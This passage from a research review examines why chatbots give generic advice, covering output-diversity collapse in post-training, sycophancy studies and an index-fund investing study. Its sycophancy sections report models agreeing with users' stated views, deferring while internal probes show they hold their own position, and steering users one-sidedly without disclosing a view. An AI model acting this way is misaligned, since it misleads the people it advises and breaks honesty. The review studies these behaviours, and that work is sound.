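Sharpening a model's preferences doesn't necessarily make its advice generic, because the formula applies separately to each question, with whatever facts it includes. Suppose the base model recommends distinctive work 60% of the time to builders in general and 20% of the time to those whose main customer must take the lowest bid. If the two recommendations are equally good and γ is 3, those figures become 77% and about 2%. The tuned model gives the same answer more often than the base model in each case, but the fact about the customer changes how often it recommends distinctive work by 75 percentage points instead of 40.

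The result is different if the base model barely uses the facts. If the customer's rule only lowers the share for distinctive work from 70% to 55%, distinctive work is still the more likely answer, and strong enough sharpening would make the model recommend it to nearly every builder. So preference tuning could explain why ChatGPT's strategic advice shifted by only 11% with context only if the model made little use of context before tuning, or if tuning did something besides sharpening. For instance, raters who see a short answer and know little about building might reward a confident general recommendation over one that depends on an unfamiliar detail.

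### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The best evidence on which stage causes the narrowing comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 versions of the small Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested topics, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. The versions are the base model and three lines of models trained from it:

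- The Think line reasons step by step before answering. Its example answers came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It started from the fine-tuned Think model, then learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- The RL-Zero line went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no example answers or preference pairs.

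For their main measure of variety, Karouzos and colleagues used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the distance between every two answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, for all 15 tasks and for PRISM, a set of prompts they used to test whether training imposes one perspective on contested topics. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

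| Line | Tasks | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | All | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Think | PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct | All | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct | PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero | All | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| RL-Zero | PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned to imitate example answers, before preference tuning began. The Instruct line fits the preference-tuning view better, but it too lost more variety in supervised fine-tuning than in preference tuning. Vo and colleagues tested arbitrary choices, also on a small Olmo 3 model, and found that the share of questions with a strongly repeated answer rose most during supervised fine-tuning.

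Karouzos and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Making the Think models answer without reasoning first lowered their accuracy on hard problems but did not restore the variety. The sampling temperature, which was 0.6 throughout, can't account for a 62% fall either, because the base model's answers were only 11% less varied at 0.6 than at its recommended temperature of 1.

The contrast between Think and Instruct suggests that the loss of variety depends on the training data as much as on the method. Both lines went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but lost variety at different stages. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had 38% of the variety left, and rose to 62% after more supervised fine-tuning on examples from more sources. If imitation always narrowed a model, this second round should have reduced the variety further.

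But the comparison is not a clean experiment. Preference tuning may have removed little variety from the Think line only because little was left. The Instruct line's preference data also included extra pairs judged by a GPT model, which could have increased the loss of variety at that stage. Karouzos and colleagues note that both lines ended with about a third of their original variety, and suggest that the data affects when variety is lost more than how much is lost overall. But the two results are not independent, because the Instruct line started from a Think model and used the same pool of prompts for preference tuning.

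RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety, but it was a much worse assistant, so a developer could not simply skip the other training stages to get more varied advice. It solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

### What the fall on contested topics means

PRISM is the part of this study closest to requests for advice. By another measure, the base model gave the equivalent of 4.6 clearly different answers in every 16, and the finished Think and Instruct models gave 1.6. The 78% figure doesn't show that training removed 78% of the opinions.

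Some of the base model's variety was probably useless. A base model may give off-topic answers, and two irrelevant answers can differ greatly in meaning. When Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare answers on PRISM, it chose the finished Think model's answer over the base model's 94% of the time. For the Instruct model, the figure was 91%. An AI judge may be biased toward familiar answers, but a gap this large suggests a real improvement.

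The measure could also place opposing answers close together. For example, an answer that supports canceling student debt and one that opposes it may use many of the same ideas. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used a second model to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On their scale, a score above 1 means that the answers contradict each other more than they agree. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The Think model's answers had become far more alike in content but still often conflicted. The researchers could not tell whether the conflicts reflected a range of views or just inconsistency.

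### Lost errors and lost good answers

When a program can check the answers, researchers can separate harmful narrowing from improvement. A model that gets the same sum wrong in five ways gives more varied answers than one that always gets it right, but losing that variety does no harm. On six tasks, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct answers only.

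On a test of following instructions about format, such as a required length, 83% of the fall in variety remained when only correct answers were counted, so most of the lost variety was in good answers. For mathematics the figure was between 57% and 64%. On two sets of programming problems it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the variety lost there came from programs that didn't work.

Nobody can make the same separation between bad advice and advice worth hearing in the builder's case. If strategic advice resembles the programming problems, training mostly removed bad advice and left the builder better off. If it resembles the format test, which many different texts can pass, training mostly removed advice worth hearing. The second seems more likely, though this is a guess, for questions with several defensible answers.

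### When fine-tuning widens the range

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match its examples, so the model should also reproduce their lack of variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested this with stories that begin "Once upon a time". They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, measuring how much the stories varied in features such as location, genre and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, variety also fell as they used more examples. A larger model can imitate its examples more closely, so if those examples cover few subjects, its output becomes narrower.

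Springer and colleagues then changed the training to test this explanation. They added short notes on topics, people and events to the pretraining documents, so that the model learned to produce notes before the text. Fine-tuning then taught the model how to write an answer from a given set of notes, but did not change how it chose the notes. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed roughly 85% of the gap in variety with the base model on the story test. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the Olmo 3 results, because the researchers changed the training instead of only comparing its stages. It suggests that a model can learn to answer well without also learning to choose from only a few subjects.

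*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) found that fine-tuning can correct a model whose answers vary too little or too much. The paper measures the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If 60% of people answer "distinctive work" and 40% answer "price", two people's answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two answers from a model that splits 95/5 match with probability 0.905, 1.74 times as often. A ratio of 1 would mean the model's answers vary as much as people's do.

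Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistant models on real people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough survey data all four came close to 1. They repeated the experiment with programs that people had written to solve coding problems. The ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models varied more than people did, and fine-tuning moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the difference between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the people's answers and the model's. A model that learns the people's answers well enough must therefore vary about as much as they do.

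In both this study and that of Springer and colleagues, who found that more examples reduced variety, the model took on the variety of its examples. The survey data contained many people's answers to the same question, while ordinary fine-tuning data usually has one polished answer to each prompt, often from one of a few models. A developer who wanted advice as varied as that of informed people could presumably fine-tune on many advisers' answers to each case, although nobody in these studies tried this with advice.

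This argument applies only to imitation. It does not rule out preference tuning as a cause, because preference tuning trains a model to earn a high reward instead of copying its training examples faithfully. Skobelev and colleagues say that its narrowing effects would remain however much preference data a developer collected. Other studies have found that preference tuning reduced variety more than it did in the Think line. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) report in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization removed it. Skobelev and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which reinforcement learning from human preferences made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference on an instruction-following test. The stage responsible seems to depend on the model, the data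 and the task, so a general claim that preference tuning is the cause goes too far.

### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced one stock answer back to the training data. They asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, for 20,000 stories, with prompts as plain as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, such as "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and about half had a lighthouse.

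The models did not get this from ordinary fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in their stories, but 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels and 4 times in fiction from Olmo 3's pretraining text. In the stories used to train Olmo 3 after pretraining, it appeared 52.7 times per million words. Of those 78,958 stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% for preference tuning and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

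A pattern found in about 4% of the later training stories, and almost nowhere in the pretraining text, therefore came to dominate what the models wrote. This is hard to explain if models just repeat what is common in their text. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which appear in many of the other stories, and that the lighthouse keeper is a safe choice.

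Hamilton and Mimno's evidence doesn't establish which documents the pattern came from, although Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe the study as tracing it to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno searched for words including "baker" and "mayor", so some of the 3,053 stories may be unrelated to the pattern. Nobody has removed those stories and retrained the model to see whether Elias disappears. Other models also wrote many of Olmo 3's examples, and those models may already have had the pattern and passed it on.

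Removing a model's most common answer might not help much. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied character names in stories by 20 models and found that banning the most common names led the models to settle on new ones. If business advice works the same way, a model told not to recommend differentiation might start recommending partnerships to everyone.

The lighthouse stories suggest where to look for the origin of strategic advice. Romasanta and colleagues pointed to the vast number of articles and posts that praise differentiation. But a few thousand example answers about business, written by another model or chosen for their pleasant tone, might matter more. A count of the recommendations in Olmo 3's published data should therefore include the later training data as well as the pretraining text.

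### Which answer wins

Measures of variety can't show which advice a model has come to give most often. If people split 60/40 in favor of distinctive work and a model splits 40/60, two of the model's answers are as likely to match as two people's. Skobelev and colleagues' ratio would be a perfect 1, even though the model more often recommends the opposite course. Similarly, after a 78% fall in variety on PRISM, the answers that remain could be the most popular view, the most cautious one or a balanced list of pros and cons.

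Even under the typicality formula, the most common recommendation in the training text doesn't always become the model's most likely one. The formula sharpens the probabilities of particular texts, and a recommendation can appear in many texts. Suppose that a base model recommends distinctive work 60% of the time, spread evenly over six different answers, and price 40% of the time, spread evenly over two. Each answer in favor of distinctive work has a probability of 10%, and each in favor of price has 20%. If γ is 3 and all eight answers are equally good, the share for price rises to 73%, because the answers that recommend it vary less in wording.

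Karouzos and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, give a small example of a popular answer that is wrong. Taking the most frequent of a model's 16 answers usually improves accuracy in mathematics, but here it lowered the finished Think model's score from 8.6% to 6.9%. The researchers attribute this drop to the model settling on the misconception. However, the base model's score also fell, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so its most frequent answers were often wrong before any later training.

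Researchers could test this directly by giving each published version of Olmo 3 the seven strategic choices. A base model needs an opening to continue, such as a consultant's report that breaks off just before its recommendation, and the researchers could measure the probability of each option. If the base model already chose differentiation 90% of the time, the training text would be the likely source of the preference. If it chose differentiation 60% of the time and the finished model 95%, later training would have exaggerated an existing preference. If the base model favored low cost, later training would have reversed its preference. The researchers could also vary the facts of the case to find out at which stage, if any, the model stops taking them into account.

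## The view that models say what users want to hear

Raters can reward an answer for agreeing with them as well as for sounding familiar, so a model trained on their choices could learn sycophancy. Suppose two builders run identical firms. One tells the chatbot that they love distinctive work, and the other says they plan to cut prices. A sycophantic model would encourage both builders.

### How approval can teach agreement

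Many prompts used in preference tuning contain an opinion. If raters choose answers that support the opinion slightly more often than answers that question it, tuning will make supportive answers more likely.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three collections of human choices, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries.

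Users are often right, so some of this agreement is deserved. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, which are closer to the builder's question, the gap was 14.7 points in HH-RLHF, 19.6 in Chatbot Arena and 3.3 in Community Alignment. Raters seem to like agreement on questions of judgment, but how much varies with who they are and what the researchers ask them to do.

Even a weak preference for agreement could have a large effect. Leaving out ties, the HH-RLHF raters favored the more agreeable answer by 35.5 to 24.9, or about 1.43 to 1. If β is 0.1, as in the earlier example of a 60% preference, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.43 to the tenth power, or about 35. A model that agreed with half of its users before tuning would then agree with 97% of them. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives 73%. Both calculations assume that the two answers differ only in how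 agreeable they are, but real answers also differ in other ways, such as accuracy and length.

AI raters can introduce the same pressure by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with instructions that emphasized each of 20 values, and again with instructions that emphasized its opposite. The models trained to favor the values wrongly agreed in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favor the opposites. The effect is small, although the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the effect went in both directions.

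### Sycophancy before preference tuning

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small models after each stage of training. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would side with the user about half the time. The table gives the percentage of answers that sided with the user.

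| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

The base models sided with the user more than 70% of the time, before any preference tuning. People who describe themselves as conservative usually go on to give conservative answers, so these models may just have been continuing the text in the user's voice. Yang and colleagues also tested whether models abandon correct answers under pressure and whether they flatter people who ask for personal advice. Across the three tests and three models, preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

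These results don't entirely rule out human approval as a cause. Olmo 3's preference pairs came from other models instead of human raters, so its small rise during preference tuning is weak evidence of what people reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, which had themselves been through preference tuning, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. A preference for agreement could have passed from raters to a large model and then, through its example answers, to a small one. Olmo 3's largest rise, 11.7 points, came in the final stage of reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage included general chat as well as checkable tasks.

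### Following one user and pleasing most users

The complaint that chatbots tell people what they want to hear combines two claims. A model might agree with the user's own opinion, or it might give everyone the answer that most people would like. Preference tuning could teach a model to agree with users through prompts that state an opinion, and to give widely liked answers through prompts that don't.

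A model that tells each user what that user wants to hear will give different advice to people in the same circumstances if their preferences differ, while a model that gives the most widely welcome answer will give them all the same advice. Suppose that a hundred builders have similar firms, and 60 would like to hear "distinctive work" while 40 would like to hear "price". The first model would recommend distinctive work to 60 of them and price to 40, and the second would recommend distinctive work to all hundred.

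A model that follows users' preferences could still give uniform advice if nearly all users came with the same idea. For example, it would tell builders who had all read the same management books that the books were right. But this can't explain the results of the basic trendslop trials, in which nobody stated a preference.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes "substantive" sycophancy, in which the model's judgment shifts to suit the user, from "social" sycophancy, such as praise and validation, which may leave the judgment unchanged. For example, a chatbot can call a user's plan exciting and still give the same recommendation it gives everyone else.

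Models seem to have a default position but shift from it depending on who is asking. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes. When given no information about the user, 19 models scored greener than the average respondent on both of the survey's scales, which cover feelings and beliefs about the environment. The researchers then told three of the models who was asking, for example a chief financial officer or an employee of an environmental group. On scales from 0 to 10, the answers moved by an average distance of 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 0.74 for GPT-5.2.

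Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may infer from them what a user wants to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models claims that called for some disagreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the profile just before the claim raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, from almost nothing for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. The personas and claims were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown, but the direction was the same for every model. Stored profiles should therefore make advice less uniform, because models would agree too readily with each user.

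### Testing advice with opposite leanings

A researcher can test whether a model follows its user by asking the same question twice, leaning toward a different side each time. If the advice reverses, the model is following the user. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) applied this idea to six models and found that answers moved further when the wording expressed more certainty.

The test has two limits. Giving both users the same advice isn't evidence that a model is trying to please most people, because a model that repeated its training text or had found the better option would do the same. A user's leaning can also be relevant information. A builder who loves distinctive work will probably do it better than one who finds architects tiresome, so a good adviser might reasonably adjust its advice a little.

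Pradhan and colleagues carried out the most detailed version for advice. Their 220 contested questions included 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They put each question to six models in four framings:

- In the forced choice, the model saw both positions and had to pick one. The researchers repeated this six times and treated the result as the model's own position.
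- In advocacy, the user asked for the strongest argument for one position.
- In the hypothetical, the user had been asked the question, leaned toward one position and wanted help thinking it through.
- In advice, the user faced the decision personally and again stated a leaning.

The last three framings ran three times for each position, always in a new conversation. Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for support of the side that the model had picked in the forced choice. Let a be the score when the user leans toward the model's side, and b the score when the user leans against it. The two measures are

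own influence: m = (a + b)/2

user's influence: d = (a − b)/2.

A model that always argues for its own side has m = 4 and d = 0, and one that always follows the user has m = 0 and d = 4.

One question was whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. In the forced choice, Claude Sonnet 5 picked "acceptable". Its reply to a user who leaned the same way scored +1.5. When a user leaned the other way, the model called a blanket rule against asking "probably too absolute", and that reply scored +2.0. For this pair of replies, m is 1.75 and d is −0.25. The advice favored the model's own choice in both cases, slightly more so for the user who disagreed.

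### Six models on public policy

All six models could argue for either side on request. In the advocacy framing, d averaged 3.87 across all the questions and m was close to zero. Differences in the other framings therefore reflect how the models respond to people who want help deciding, not what they can argue.

The next table covers the hypothetical framing on the policy questions. Its two score columns show the average scores a and b, calculated by adding and subtracting the influence measures.

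| Model | Own influence (m) | User's influence (d) | Score if user agrees | Score if user disagrees | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

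Ministral, Qwen and GPT usually gave arguments for the side the user leaned toward, for example on whether to cancel student debt. Claude Sonnet and Muse mostly reached no verdict.

Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, which fits particular replies better than its policy advice as a whole. On student debt, Grok opened every reply with "No" whichever way the user leaned. But its average score with users who disagreed was only 0.11, close to neutral, so if it pushed its own side that hard on some questions, it must have yielded to users on others.

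Models may sometimes follow a user's leaning for reasons other than sycophancy. A person who states a leaning and adds "Help me think this through" could be asking for help making the case for it, and a model that interprets the request this way isn't flattering the user. When the user faced a real decision, the user's influence fell by about half a point on average across all the questions, while the models' own influence hardly changed.

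The models also followed users most on policy. On moral dilemmas, they pushed their own positions more than four times as hard. None of the questions concerned business strategy, but some of the software questions come close. One was whether a small team should run its service on Kubernetes, a powerful and complicated system, or pay a cloud company to manage that side of the work. Qwen, which followed users closely on policy, recommended the managed service to both users and scored +4.0 each time. It justified this as "industry best practice", which amounts to popular advice. A single example can't establish how Qwen behaves across software questions, but it shows that a model can be sycophantic on a policy question such as student debt and still give generic advice about software.

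### Positions that do not appear in the answer

Ministral, at least, seems to follow its user despite having a position of its own. Pradhan and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of the three models whose weights are public. On policy, where Ministral almost always argued for the user's side, a probe identified Ministral's own side with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53.

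The researchers then found the direction in that activity that separates agreement with a request from disagreement, and pushed the activity along it, away from the side each model favored. In the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's advice also reversed, while Muse's barely moved. A random push of the same size left the advice almost unchanged, so disturbance alone didn't cause the reversals. The same push had little effect in advocacy, where the models still argued for whichever side the user had requested.

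This evidence has weaknesses. At full strength, the push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a push half as strong left 96% of them readable and moved the advice in the same direction. Pradhan and colleagues also warn that the probes may partly detect a general assistant-like manner instead of a judgment about the question. They could not run either experiment on GPT, Grok or Claude, whose weights are private.

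A user's opinion may influence a model's answer through a mechanism separate from the model's factual knowledge. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced sycophancy to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Disabling those heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. If sycophancy can be removed without removing knowledge, it is probably something added to a model's judgment rather than a lack of judgment.

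A model's own position can also affect its advice without the user knowing. In the hypothetical framing, replies criticized the user's view one-sidedly 46% of the time when that view conflicted with the model's own side, and 16% of the time when it matched. In 85% of these critical replies, the model did not state any view as its own. The share that did ranged from 42% for Claude Sonnet to about 1% for Grok and none for Muse.

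A user who reads Grok's "No" knows that the reply disagrees, even if Grok never writes "I think". The steering in the reply about rent is harder to notice, because the reply offered to test the user's view and then sided against it. Undisclosed steering of this kind has the opposite effect to sycophancy, because it moves people who disagree toward the same position. A model that steers many builders this way makes their plans more alike.

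### What agreeable advice does to judgment

Experiments with users suggest that sycophantic advice does some harm. A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, cited by Pradhan and colleagues, found that sycophantic systems weakened people's intentions to act considerately toward others and made them more dependent on the system. Yang and colleagues mention other experiments in which sycophantic models misled novices solving problems, and made people more overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

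Warning people about sycophancy may not help much. Pradhan and colleagues report that in a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, telling people a system was sycophantic changed what they thought of it but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. It is less certain that ordinary conversation with a model influences people, since Pradhan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models not steered toward a side had no detectable influence.

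Telling users what they want to hear does a different harm from giving them generic advice. If a model encourages one builder's plan to do distinctive work and another's plan to cut prices, the industry stays as varied as before, but both builders become surer of their plans without learning anything new about their customers.

### OpenAI's stated choice

A model's developer partly decides how far the model should follow its user. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI organizes the document around five values and calls the first, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach. OpenAI had explained in March that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on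 OpenAI's own view of what is good for society.

A model can be faithful to what people intend without agreeing with what they believe. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". On this approach, a model should warn the builder that cheaper rivals may win most of the bids, then help with distinctive work if the builder still wants it. It would give different advice to two builders with different aims, without being sycophantic to either.

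OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully match the Spec, and GPT-5.6 Terra's replies on policy may be an example. The aim predates the revision. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* describes the company's work in October 2025 to stop ChatGPT from voicing political opinions of its own or amplifying users' emotional political language. Terra rarely argued for a side of its own on policy, but it strengthened whichever side the user took.

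### Generic advice and hedging

Models' tendency to agree with the individual user explains very little generic advice, because it makes advice depend on the person asking. The tendency was strongest on public policy, where the same model gave opposite answers to different people. It could make advice uniform only among users who already share an opinion, and none of these studies measured how often people asking for advice share one.

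Crowd-pleasing could explain more, since the models in the trendslop trials preferred augmentation to automation and the long term to the short term, and most people would probably rather hear those answers. But agreeable answers are often familiar too, so typicality bias predicts many of the same choices. Crowd-pleasing is therefore a plausible cause with little direct evidence. To test it, researchers could ask people to rate how pleasant and how familiar each strategic option sounds, then check which rating better predicts what the models recommend.

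Hedging is a poor way to please a user who has already stated a leaning, because agreement would please them more. Claude Sonnet and Muse could have agreed with the user in every policy conversation, but they reached no verdict in almost nine out of ten. Sonnet typically opened by offering to "pressure-test" the user's view, which is unlikely to flatter many people. Some researchers nevertheless define hedging as sycophancy. One of the tests that Yang and colleagues used counts a reply as socially sycophantic if it avoids direct guidance.

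Deliberate neutrality fits these replies better. Both models were more willing to push a position on moral dilemmas than on policy questions, although moral dilemmas can upset people as much as politics does. Pradhan and colleagues point out that companies publish tests of political bias, and say they could find no comparable test for contested moral advice. This doesn't prove what the companies intended. Muse's hedging also concealed firmer choices than Sonnet's did. When they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

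Political neutrality is a less convincing explanation for the hybrid trap, since nobody would accuse ChatGPT of bias for preferring low cost to differentiation. The opposite-leanings test would help here as well. If the model switched from "do both" to "distinctive work" for a builder who leaned that way, and to "price" for one who leaned the other way, the hybrid answer would look like a guess at what would please a user whose leaning it didn't know. If it still told both builders to "do both", sycophancy toward the individual user would not be the cause.

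## The view that common advice is usually good advice

Advice can be right even if a model picked it up from blog posts or from raters who like familiar answers. Doctors tell nearly every smoker to stop, and this is good advice even though it is generic. The defense of common advice is strongest in cases like this, where experts agree on an answer and many people ignore it, because repeating the answer does some good each time someone acts on it.

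Defenders can also argue that attention to individual cases sometimes makes advice worse. Suppose a standard recommendation is right for 900 people in every 1,000. An adviser who gives it to everyone is right 900 times. An adviser who looks for exceptions spots 60 of the 100 real ones, but mistakes 10% of the other 900 people for exceptions, and so is right for 60 + 810 = 870 people. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the second adviser does more harm than the first. So it may be right for a model's advice to barely change with the facts, provided that the standard answer is right often enough.

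### Investors who asked a chatbot

The best evidence for this view comes from personal investing. Finance professors have long recommended index funds, which hold small amounts of every company in a market, but many people still pick individual stocks. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied what happened when US investors began using a chatbot, based on ChatGPT and Gemini, that a wealth-management platform introduced in November 2024. The platform's records link investors' questions and the chatbot's answers to the investors' later trades.

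In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026) gives further details of the study, which his doctoral student conducted. The data include 70,000 pairs of questions and answers. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their prompts, but the assistant recommended buying a fund in 18% of its answers. When the investor hadn't mentioned a particular stock, about 90% of the assistant's recommendations to buy were for funds. Within ten trading days, investors had acted on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase.

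Baldinger used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in purchases among investors who start using the assistant with the change over the same months among investors who haven't started yet. This design is meant to account for two problems: people who try a chatbot may already prefer index funds, and the whole market may have moved toward funds in the meantime. Suppose index funds go from 33% to 43% of purchases among investors who start using the assistant, and from 33% to 35% among those who haven't. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 8 percentage points. "Staggered" means that people adopt at different times, so someone who starts in June can serve until then as a comparison for someone who started in March.

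Baldinger found that adoption raised investment in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points. According to Gupta, this was about 23% of the average before adoption, which implies a rise from roughly 33% to 41% of new purchases. The effect appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later. The design assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the assistant, and Gupta reports no sign that they were diverging before adoption.

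That check can't rule out that some people decided to tidy up their investments and started using the chatbot in the same month. A change to the assistant provides a second test. In December 2025 the platform rewrote the hidden instructions that accompany every question, to encourage recommendations of specific securities, and reversed the change in January. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 points while the new instructions were in force and fell by 8 points afterwards. Investors did not choose those dates, so it is much less likely that they had simply decided to reform their finances. The result should also worry anyone whose platform earns more from some funds than from others, since a few lines of hidden text changed what people bought.

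### What the investors gained

To estimate the benefit, Baldinger calculated return loss, the expected return that an investor gives up by holding too few different assets for the amount of risk taken. Let σ be the volatility of the investor's whole portfolio (how widely its returns vary), and μ its expected return above that of safe savings. Let S be the extra return that a well-diversified fund is expected to earn for each unit of volatility. In its usual form,

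return loss = Sσ − μ.

Suppose a broad fund is expected to earn 6% a year more than safe savings, with a volatility of 15%, so S is 0.4. An investor's portfolio of a few stocks and some cash has a volatility of 12% and an expected extra return of 3.8%. If the investor instead put 80% in the fund and 20% in safe savings, the volatility would still be 12%, but the expected extra return would be 0.4 × 12% = 4.8%. The return loss is therefore one percentage point a year.

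The assistant reduced return loss by 43 basis points on average, and by 101 for the less diversified portfolios. Those reductions are worth $430 and $1,010 a year on $100,000 of investments. Gupta compares the average gain to the gap between investors who are good with numbers and those who aren't.

These gains are expected values from a model of returns. Some investors will have done worse by following the advice, for example by selling a stock just before it doubled. The data come from a single platform, Mezzi, for which Baldinger worked as an unpaid contractor. People who sign up for a wealth-management service and link their accounts to it may be more willing than most people to take its advice.

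A single Vanguard fund that covers the whole US stock market, VTI, received 54% of the recommendations. But the assistant could see each investor's holdings, and it used them to explain why that person should buy a fund. An investor with too much money in one chipmaker and another with only bank shares might therefore get different reasons for buying the same fund. Answers that drew more on the portfolio were more likely to persuade, while drawing on other personal details made no detectable difference.

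That recommendation is still generic by the definition used here, because it stays the same when the facts change. It is also good, because a broad fund fixes both portfolios. Gupta suspects that people ignored the professors partly because their advice seemed generic, and that reasons specific to each person made the same advice convincing. The builder might also find generic advice more convincing if it mentions the firm's forty employees.

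Gupta thinks the models' tendency to recommend Vanguard may come from Reddit, which has a large community of index-fund enthusiasts. If so, the models are repeating what is popular in their training text, as Romasanta and colleagues argue they do in strategy advice, and investors benefit from it.

### A lifetime of following the advice

Baldinger's investors asked for advice over several months. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen to someone who took a model's advice for life. They first asked about 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. One respondent, aged 23, wanted to start investing on $30,000 a year in a "smart and somewhat safe way".

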